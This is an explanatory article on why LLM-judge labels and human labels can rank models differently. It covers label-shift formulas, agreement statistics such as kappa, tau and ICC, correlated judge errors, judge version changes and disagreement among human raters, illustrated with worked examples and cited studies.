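# Why judge-labelled and human-labelled evaluation sets disagree about which model is better

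## Evaluation sets, labellers and sources

Researchers compare machine-learning models by scoring each one on an evaluation set, a collection of texts, each with a reference label such as "correct", "toxic" or "better than the alternative". The labeller is the person or system that assigns the labels. For most of the field's history, labellers were people. Since about 2023, the labeller has often been an LLM judge (or simply "judge"), a large language model that labels or scores text in place of a person. Many projects now use both kinds of labeller, and sometimes the model that scores highest on a judge-labelled set is not the one that scores highest on a human-labelled set.

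Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used both human and model labellers in one experiment. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, would answer a maths problem correctly, using the model's internal activations before it had written a word. The problems came from three collections. Each collection supplied 10,000 answers for training, of which the team kept a tenth for validation, and another 1,000 for the final test. GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, labelled the training and validation answers as correct or incorrect. Master's students in technical subjects, paid 16 euros an hour, labelled the test answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o mini's on 90.9% of test answers for AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), 94.8% for Cn-K12 (Chinese school exercises) and 93.4% for Olympiad (competition problems).

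Validation accuracy is the share of answers on which the classifier reproduces GPT-4o mini's label, and test accuracy is the share on which it reproduces the students' label. The two labellers disagree on 9.1% of answers in AQuA, 6.6% in Olympiad and 5.2% in Cn-K12, and a classifier cannot match both labellers on any of these answers. These shares are not small compared with the classifier's lead over BERT, an older language model that saw only the text, which was 6.5 points on AQuA, 7.3 on Olympiad and 2.9 on Cn-K12. Afzal and colleagues advise caution about using judge labels for evaluation.

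A validation set is the set that developers use to choose between models or settings, and here it is usually judge-labelled. A gold set has human labels, and developers treat it as the standard, although its labels can still contain errors, since people disagree too. Each text has a source, such as a forum, a news corpus or the outputs of a particular model, and the source mix is the share of the set that each source supplies. A classifier's learned signal is whatever it has picked up from labelled text and uses to predict labels.

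In the second half of the same experiment, Afzal and colleagues repeated the work with answers from Mistral-7B, this time using GPT-4o mini to label everything, including the test set. BERT, retrained for each model and given complete AQuA answers, scored 50.6% on Llama's answers and 71.8% on Mistral's. Mistral's wrong answers often included remarks that the question might be faulty, and BERT may have learned to spot these remarks, which would be a signal specific to that source. But the labeller changed along with the source, so the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the 21-point difference.

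Model judges are attractive because they are cheap and can label answers at scale. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that human assessors need coordination, training and time. A model returns labels almost at once, and Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess search results for Bing. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in five weeks, at list prices between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a maths answer with its question and reference solution runs to 1,000 tokens, input for the 30,000 Llama training and validation answers costs about $4.50 with GPT-4o mini, which is at the bottom of that price range. Students who needed two minutes per answer would take 1,000 hours and cost 16,000 euros.

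### Two ways for a set to change

Statisticians call a difference between the populations behind two datasets a distribution shift. Write X for a text and Y for its label. P(X) describes which texts appear and how often, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given text receives a given label. Together they fix the composition of a labelled set:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Either factor can change while the other stays the same. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict from demographics whether someone has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already predicted poorly, which is a change in P(X). Or people with the same demographics may be employed at different rates in the two states, which is a change in P(Y|X).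 To measure how much each change contributed to the drop, Cai and colleagues vary one factor and hold the other fixed. They can compare P(Y|X) only for the kinds of people who occur in both states.

Text classification has the same two cases, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a given post expresses the same sentiment on either of two social platforms, but the mix of posts differs, so P(X) changes. In the second, news articles are sorted into local and world news, and the right label depends on where the newspaper is based, even though the articles may be identical.

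Replacing the labeller changes P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the inputs, but leaves P(X), the distribution of the inputs, the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this change annotation shift, and their examples include health centres that grade the same kind of scan on slightly different scales. On the 1,000 AQuA test answers, GPT-4o mini's labels differ from the students' on 91. Switching from one set of labels to the other doesn't change a classifier's predictions, which depend on its input and not on the reference labels. Its score can still rise or fall, even though the truth about each algebra problem is fixed, because the score compares those predictions with the recorded labels.

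The labeller effect is the change in a model's score when the labeller changes but the texts stay the same. The source effect is the change in score when the mix of sources changes but the labeller stays the same. Switching from a judge-labelled validation set to a gold set drawn from other sources can involve both effects.

Even when nothing has shifted, scores vary by chance because any evaluation set is a finite sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates the standard error, the typical size of this variation, as about 4 percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy on 164 items. With 1,000 items it falls to 1.6. If the two Cn-K12 scores in the maths experiment are treated as independent, their difference of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so chance alone could have produced the lead. The AQuA lead is roughly three standard errors, which makes it harder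 to attribute to chance. The standard errors for both leads are probably too large, since both classifiers were tested on the same questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that question-specific effects then largely cancel, making the comparison more precise.

Increasing the sample size distinguishes noise from a shift caused by the labeller, because noise shrinks as the set grows while the labeller effect settles at its true value. A judge-labelled set ten times larger gives a better estimate of how the models rank under that judge's labels. If people would rank the models differently, the extra items only increase confidence in the wrong order.

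### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure of how far two labellers agree is raw agreement, the share of items to which they give the same label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found values from 0.66 to 0.96 between judges and experts across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. The trouble with raw agreement is that two labellers who both use one label most of the time will agree often whether or not they respond to the same things in the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

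kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what the two would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than that baseline. Suppose a judge and a group of people label 100 answers, most of them good:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
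| Judge: correct | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Judge: incorrect | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the human labellers each marked 94 of the 100 answers correct, and they agreed on 90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The judge found one of the six answers that people marked incorrect. Marking every answer correct would have matched the human labels 94% of the time.

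Real cases can be more extreme. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports two raters who agreed on 98% of 100 items with a kappa of 0.00, because one of them answered yes every time. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, by Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials with 84.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.042. Zec and colleagues regard such results as a paradox that misrepresents good agreement, and recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which sets expected agreement much lower when one label dominates. AC1 for the table above is 0.89, which is high for a judge that missed five of six bad answers. Anyone who cares about the rare label will learn more from the four counts than from either coefficient.

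Balanced sets avoid the difficulty. Half the answers in the maths experiment were correct, so expected agreement is 50% and the reported agreement rates correspond to kappas of about 0.82, 0.90 and 0.87. Norman and colleagues found much weaker agreement on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, where raw agreement was about 85% but kappa was about 0.48. On an evenly split two-way choice, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.48 is probably due to their raw figure leaving out the comparisons that people called ties.

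### Agreement on rankings

Someone choosing between models may not care about individual labels as long as the models are ranked correctly. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings, and without ties the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2. With four models there are six pairs, so if a judge-labelled set and a gold set disagree only about which of the top two is better, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau would be the same if they disagreed only about the bottom two, though that usually matters much less.

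High agreement on labels does not guarantee a high tau, or vice versa. Label measures count the disputed items, whereas a ranking depends on how those items are distributed across the models.

A judge can mislabel a fifth of the items without changing the order of the models. Suppose three classifiers match the human labels on 80%, 70% and 60% of items, and the judge flips one label in five at random. Against the judge's labels, a classifier with human-label accuracy s scores 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) on average, which gives 68%, 62% and 56%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows more generally that when scores have two levels, a judge that behaves the same way towards every model provides enough information to recover the ranking. This guarantee fails with three or more levels.

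A judge that agrees with people on 97 of 100 items can still reverse the order of two models. For example, model A might match the human labels on 80 items and model B on 79. If A gives the human label on all three disputed items and B gives the judge's, then A scores 77 against the judge's labels and B scores 82.

Published comparisons also show that agreement on individual labels is only loosely related to agreement on system rankings. Dietz and colleagues cite work on dialogue systems in which the system rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, and they recommend checking the labels directly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the order of judges from best to worst changes substantially depending on whether they are tested on agreement on single items or on how well they rank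 whole systems.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, provide the cleanest measurement because they take both statistics from the same items. They gave five judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a request, see answers from two anonymous systems, and vote for the better one. The comparisons covered nine systems, which make 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in opposite order |
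|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Every kappa is low, partly because Han and Kim dropped the comparisons that users had called ties but let the judges return ties, each of which counts as a disagreement. The reference is also a single user's vote. Even so, two of the judges nearly reproduced the human ranking, while Luna's ranking was almost unrelated to it. The median tau was 0.67. Han and Kim had predicted that it would exceed 0.8, based on the common view that judges can be poor on single items and still rank systems well.

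Among these five judges, a higher kappa went with an equal or higher tau, so kappa was some guide to tau. But no one could have predicted from the kappas alone that a rise from 0.22 to 0.27 would come with a drop from six reversed pairs to two. Tau also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. For every judge, Han and Kim found that random errors at the judge's overall error rate could have produced the observed tau.

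## How a change of labeller reorders models

Suppose two models have each sorted the same 1,000 posts into toxic and harmless, and we score their predictions against two sets of reference labels, one from a judge and one from a group of people. If the judge and the people agree on a post, a model is either right under both sets of labels or wrong under both. Any difference between a model's two scores therefore comes from the posts that the judge and the people label differently.

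With only two possible labels, a model must match either the judge or the people on every disputed item. Write d for the share of items that are disputed, and a for the model's siding rate, the share of disputed items on which it gives the judge's label. Let u be the share of all items that are undisputed and that the model gets right. Then:

human-based score = u + d(1 − a)

judge-based score = u + da

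judge-based score − human-based score = d(2a − 1)

A model that sides with the judge on exactly half of the disputed items gets the same score from both labellers. Above one half it gains from a switch to judge labels, and below one half it loses. For two models A and B, subtracting B's equation from A's gives the effect on the gap between them:

judge-based gap = human-based gap + 2d(a_A − a_B)

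Take d = 0.15, with siding rates of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 850 undisputed items | 730 | 725 |
| Gives the human label on the 150 disputed items | 90 | 45 |
| Gives the judge's label on the 150 disputed items | 60 | 105 |
| Score against human labels | 82% | 77% |
| Score against judge labels | 79% | 83% |

A leads by 5 points under human labels and trails by 4 under the judge's, a swing of 2 × 0.15 × 0.3, or 9 points. Yet the judge and the people agree on 85% of the items, slightly more than the median in the healthcare review. Even with high overall agreement, a ranking can change when models match the judge's labels at different rates on the disputed items. Here the two models are almost level on the undisputed items, so the disputed ones determine the order. Any difference in match rates above 0.17 would have reversed A's 5-point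 lead.

Agreement does limit how large the swing can be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if only the agreement rate r is known, only a gap above 2(1 − r) guarantees the order of two models. This threshold equals 2d, or 30 points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%. The threshold assumes the worst case, in which one model's answers match the judge's labels on every disputed item and the other's match on none. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, prove a tighter condition: the order cannot change if the lead is larger than the two models' score changes added together. In the example, the changes are 3 and 6 points and the lead is only 5, so the condition is not met. Checking the condition requires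 human labels, because a score change is calculated from both sets of labels.

The formula also works when a judge grades each model's own answers as correct or incorrect. Then d, which can differ between models, is the share of a model's answers on which the judge and the people disagree, and a is the share of those disputed answers that the judge marks correct and the people mark incorrect. With more than two labels, a model may match neither labeller on a disputed item, and its score changes by d times the difference between its match rates with the judge and with the people on those items.

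The mechanism does not depend on the labeller being an LLM. Lu and colleagues re-scored fixed predictions in document-level relation extraction, where a system identifies which relations between people, places and things a document states. The original reference labels omit many true relations, and a revised version adds 10,887 of them across the 498 documents tested. Predicting one of these relations counted as an error under the old labels and as correct under the new ones. The five systems examined had each predicted between 1,344 and 5,854 of the added relations.

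Researchers report how much better such systems do on relations within a sentence than on relations across sentences. Under the old labels, this difference was 3.1 points larger for one system than for a rival, and under the new labels it was 0.5 points smaller, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Such reversals were uncommon. Lu and colleagues found 13 in 57 checks, and ten of those came from changing the systems' decision thresholds while keeping the labels the same.

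### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the judge's errors fall on items at random, as in the earlier example of three classifiers. The disputed items are then a random sample of the set, and a model that matches the human labels on a share s of all items will match them on about the same share of the disputed ones. Its siding rate is 1 − s, and the formula for the gap becomes:

judge-based gap = human-based gap × (1 − 2d)

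If 15% of labels were wrong at random, A and B would have siding rates of 0.18 and 0.23, and A's lead would shrink from 5 points to 3.5. A is still expected to rank ahead of B for any random error rate d below one half, and a larger sample can compensate for the smaller gap.

Wrong labels still distort the scores themselves. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 items, 100 wrong reference labels and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of those in the reference. Its measured accuracy drops to 74%. Its measured recall, the share of positive items it finds, drops from 80% to 50%, because half of the items with positive reference labels are really negative.

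Random errors also add noise to the gap between two models' scores, but less when the models share an answer key, because each wrong label is then wrong for both. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a coding benchmark, reports a simulation that corrupted 15% of the labels. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.57 points when the models shared the corrupted labels and 1.52 points when each model had its own.

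Many judges err more in one direction than the other, for instance by passing bad answers more often than they fail good ones. This alone does not change the order either. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels correctly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that if both rates are the same for every model, then:

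judge-based gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so the models keep their order in expectation. Random flips are the special case in which sensitivity and specificity both equal 1 − d. Raw accuracy is a poor guide to the multiplier when one label is rare. Collot and colleagues compare two safety judges on a set where 8.3% of responses are violations. The judge with 90% accuracy has a multiplier of 0.49, and the one with 85% accuracy has a multiplier of 0.61. The first would shrink a real 5-point difference between two models to about 2.5 points, and the second would shrink it to about 3.

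A judge that marks every model down by the same amount also leaves their ranking unchanged, even if its agreement with human labels is poor. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

A judge can reverse people's ranking of two models only if its error rates differ between them. If the table for A and B describes a judge grading their answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 67% on A's answers, against 94% and 54% on B's. It agrees with people on 85% of the answers from each model, but it passes nearly half of B's bad answers and a third of A's. These rates can differ because one model's answers have more of some feature that the judge rewards, or because a model makes the same mistakes as the judge.

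Mistakes that models share with the judge can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that is less accurate than all the models it evaluates, on a task with two labels. Suppose the judge is right on 84 items out of 100, and every model is also right on those 84. A model that is right on 90 items repeats the judge's wrong label on the remaining 10, so it scores 94 against the judge's labels. A model that is right on 95 repeats only 5 wrong labels and scores 89. Each additional correct answer lowers a model's score, so the judge's labels rank the models in exactly the reverse order.

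Real models only partly fit that assumption. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to label MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which it is 79% accurate, the order of ten leading models changed a great deal but did not completely reverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 71 models. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. When two models were both wrong on a question with three wrong options, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. When a judge gets a question wrong, it marks the same wrong answer as correct and the right answer as wrong.

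Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. This corresponds to a large a_A − a_B.

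Unequal siding rates do not always reorder models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used datasets, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection. Larger image classifiers reproduced the systematic errors more often than smaller ones. But correcting the labels did not change the models' order on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image set. When so few items are disputed, siding rates have to differ a lot to overturn a lead of even a few points.

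Han and Kim compared the scores that judges and users gave each company's systems to look for systematic error, which tau could not reveal. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Users ranked Anthropic's three systems last. GPT-6 Luna scored these systems 0.245 higher than users did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.104 lower. Random errors pull a weak system's score up towards 0.5, so they cannot explain why Haiku's scores were lower than users' scores.

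Haiku's bias did little harm, because it exaggerated a difference that users had also perceived. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a similar bias, and these two judges came closest to the human ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite bias and moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. A judge's systematic error can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between models in the human labels, depending on which models benefit.

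In pairwise comparisons, the effect of a judge's errors on the ranking also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all picked the human's winner exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges' rankings matched the human one much less closely when the errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality. A wrong verdict between near-equals has little effect on the ranking, since people often split on such pairs too.

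Brocai and Becker saw a similar pattern when real judges ranked 200 school texts by readability. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its final ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking almost as well, at 0.68 against 0.69. Its verdicts changed mostly on close pairs, and each change counted as a tie, which favoured neither text.

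### Errors that judges share

A vote among several judges would remove most errors if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) tested how closely such mistakes are related. They combined four language models with five prompts to make 20 automatic annotators, and had them label 2,459 YouTube replies that human coders had already labelled. The replies came from a study of whether satire and other news videos attract different kinds of discussion.

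For one concept, whether a reply is rational, almost every annotator had an accuracy of 0.84 or 0.85 against the human codes. The exceptions all used the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.45 with two of the prompts and 0.79 with another. Annotators with similar accuracy still had different labelling habits. Only four annotators, all using Llama 3.3 70B, found a share of rational replies that did not differ significantly from the human coders' share.

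If 20 annotators had each erred independently on 15% of replies, all 20 would have matched the human code on about 4% of replies, and at least 13 would have matched it on nearly every reply. In fact, all 20 matched it on about 20% of replies, and at least 13 matched it on only about 80%. The annotators therefore tended to err on the same replies.

A set of easy replies could explain part of this, so Stolwijk and colleagues simulated four groups of 20 annotators, each 85% accurate. Two groups made random errors relative to the human codes, and the other two relative to the models' most common answer. In each pair, one group made no errors on the fifth of replies on which everyone had agreed. The group closest to the data was the one based on the models' most common answer with no errors on the easy fifth. So on the harder replies, the models agreed with one another more than with the human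 coders. The simulations show that the models' disagreement with people was shared and not random, but they don't establish who was right about those replies.

Choosing the annotator with the best score did not remove the bias. Stolwijk and colleagues scored annotators by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. They measured bias by how much each annotator's labels changed the correlation between satire and a concept such as rationality. Satire had no significant correlation with rationality in the human labels, but it had a positive one in the labels from each of the 20 annotators.

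Across all concepts, F1 had no significant relation to bias. Within individual concepts, a higher F1 seemed to go with more bias, so for rationality the annotators with higher F1 gave results further from the human finding. As with A and B, the reason may be that F1 depends on how many errors of each kind there are, whereas a comparison between satire and other news depends on which group the errors fall in.

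Using a panel of judges helps less when the judges make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, because their errors were strongly correlated. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole set.

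Han and Kim found a similar excess, although part of it may come from their human labels. Among comparisons where three inexpensive judges from different companies each chose a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5%. Each comparison had only one user's vote, so an unusual vote would make all three judges count as wrong at once. Averaging many votes for each pair of systems reduces that noise. After averaging, all three judges were wrong together on only one of the 23 pairs for which users had a clear preference.

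A second judge's agreement is weak confirmation because both judges can make the same error. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong on the same one. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna filtered out most of Luna's mistakes, but it left a conclusion for only eight pairs. Without human labels, a developer who sees two judges agree cannot tell whether the agreement has filtered out mistakes or the judges share one.

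### Replacing one judge with another

Developers regularly replace a judge when a newer model comes out. The formula for the gap also applies to these replacements, with the old judge's labels in place of the human ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audits such replacements on four collections of judgments with reference labels. It compares Qwen3 judges of four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2.

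Among the Qwen3 judges, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and only on two of the collections. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 judge scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points in pairwise accuracy, and no judge ranked first on every collection. On LLMBar, more accurate judges were generally less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

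Yang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy but did not use them to rank models. A ranking could change considerably even if a new judge were as accurate as the old one. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 is 85.7% accurate on PandaLM, and a successor with the same accuracy could disagree with it on anywhere from 0% to 28.6% of the pairs, depending on how much their errors overlap.

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of help that goes beyond what a user asked for, compared three judges on a sample of 50 dialogues, keeping the conversations, scoring criteria and model responses fixed. GPT-5.5 came first overall when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when the judge was either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. In one category, Recovery, GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges. There were no human labels to check the overall order against, so the experiment shows that the result depends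 on the judge but not which judge agrees more closely with people.

Even a minor update to a judge model can reorder the texts it scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals with old and new versions of three open models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The proposals also changed order, which a uniform shift in scores would not cause. Tau between the two versions was 0.61, and 37% of the top-30% selection changed, though some of that turnover is probably random variation between runs. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a specific justification for each, and 59% of its top-30% selection differed from the old version's.

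Developers can correct a uniform shift by converting old scores to the new scale, but no conversion can restore an order that has changed, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new scores. In Zhang and Yang's data, the best conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes between proposals. They advise rescoring everything with the new judge if the order has changed, and not using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

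## What human labels can and cannot settle

When a judge-labelled set and a human-labelled set rank two models differently, developers usually trust the human-labelled set. Human labels are only a shortcut for an algebra problem, because anyone can work out the answer and may find that either the judge or the human was wrong. But whether a reply is helpful or a comment is toxic can only be checked against what people think, so human labels define the right answer. They can do this only if people agree enough for there to be a right answer, the labelling procedure captures what they think, and the labellers are the people whose opinions matter.

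### Whether people agree

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sarcastic Reddit comment that one person reads as amused, another as annoyed and a third as neutral. The paper calls this human label variation, Barbara Plank's term for disagreement that reflects real differences in interpretation. Where such disagreement is common, a judge's agreement with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with one another.

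*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when a user rejects their answer. A judge labelled each reply by whether the model maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 and the kappa between two experts was 0.54, but these aren't directly comparable because the first comes from 320 replies and the second from 100 of them. On the 69 replies that both experts labelled the same way, the judge matched them only 31 times. Its agreement rose to 85% when maintained and softened counted as one category and dropped and replaced as another. The judge therefore often missed the finer distinctions even where the experts agreed.

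Other comparisons favour the judge because they measure its agreement with a majority of people, which is steadier than any one person, but measure people's agreement with each other individually. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.724 between the majority vote of its LLM judges and the majority of five people, against 0.560 among the people themselves, and concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently gives the right answer 80% of the time. Two of them will match on 68% of items, while the majority will be right on 94%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time will match that majority on 77% of items, so it will seem to outperform people although it is no more accurate than each of them.

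He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, hold out each person in turn and compare that person with the median of the others, so that people are scored in the same way as the judge. They re-examined three collections of human ratings from software engineering using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that also works for ordered scales and more than two labellers. On code readability, a held-out student had an alpha of 0.40, while Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median human rating. Mistral Large would seem better than the students if its score were compared with the alpha of 0.23 among the nine who did the rating. The best judge from each original study scored below the held-out people overall on every criterion, although the readability gap could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently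 improve on these results.

Judges often seem to do best on the items that people disagree about most, but this result can also come from how researchers select those items. On code summaries whose content the three raters all scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the held-out raters'. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater's alpha was higher than the other two's by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. Selecting items because two raters disagree makes those two look inconsistent, whether the third labeller is a person or a model.

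Judges and people tend to find the same texts difficult. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 LLMs labelled 100 texts per task from the same written instructions, without discussing difficult cases. The humans' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them.

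In those seven tasks, the LLMs matched a held-out person on about 89% of the texts where the other two people agreed, and on 66% of those where they did not. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between LLMs and people comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. However, any two of the three people agreed on about 87% of texts, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the LLMs' mismatches fell on texts where the other two people agreed. In some of these mismatches, the held-out person disagreed with the other two, so not all of them are LLM errors.

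Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. In one task, on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, more explicit instructions raised the humans' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs rose to nearly the same level. The humans had an advantage because they had written the new instructions and had already labelled the same texts.

Emotion labelling provides evidence that LLM labels are not equivalent to human labels. Inoshita and colleagues had four LLMs label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, choosing from 28 categories. The LLMs' labels varied more on comments that people disagreed about, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. Three of the four LLMs also chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did. Ambiguity in the comments would not by itself explain why these models favour the same label.

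### Disagreement among experts

Hiring experts does not guarantee agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales together. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, and Jafari and colleagues measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

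ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from who did the rating or from chance. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. The highest ICC was 0.295, for active listening, and the lowest was 0.087, for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do).

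Averaging several raters helps if their errors are random. The average of all three psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.223 on boundaries, and by the standard formula it would take 16 such raters to reach 0.60, which the guideline calls good. But these raters also had different standards. One gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2, so averaging their scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

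Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, but their standards differ so much that models could rank differently on two gold sets of the same replies because different psychiatrists labelled them.

### What the procedure records

Most labelling tasks use forced choice, in which each person must pick a single label. Someone who thinks a comment is toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another still has to choose. The alternative is to let people mark every label they find acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls these labels a response set.

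The two procedures can favour different judges. Suppose that people and two judges label 100 comments and all agree on 80. The other 20 are ambiguous, and they receive these labels:

| Labeller | Forced choice | Response set |
|---|---|---|
| People | harmless | toxic, harmless |
| Judge 1 | harmless | harmless |
| Judge 2 | toxic | toxic, harmless |

Under forced choice, Judge 1 matches people on all 100 comments and Judge 2 matches them on 80. With response sets, Judge 2 matches on all 100 and Judge 1 on 80. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that is toxic on a reasonable reading should use Judge 2, but would choose Judge 1 if they relied on forced-choice validation.

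If half of all people call a comment toxic, that half may see only the toxic reading and the other half only the harmless one, or everyone may see both and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels alone, however many are collected, cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one label fits.

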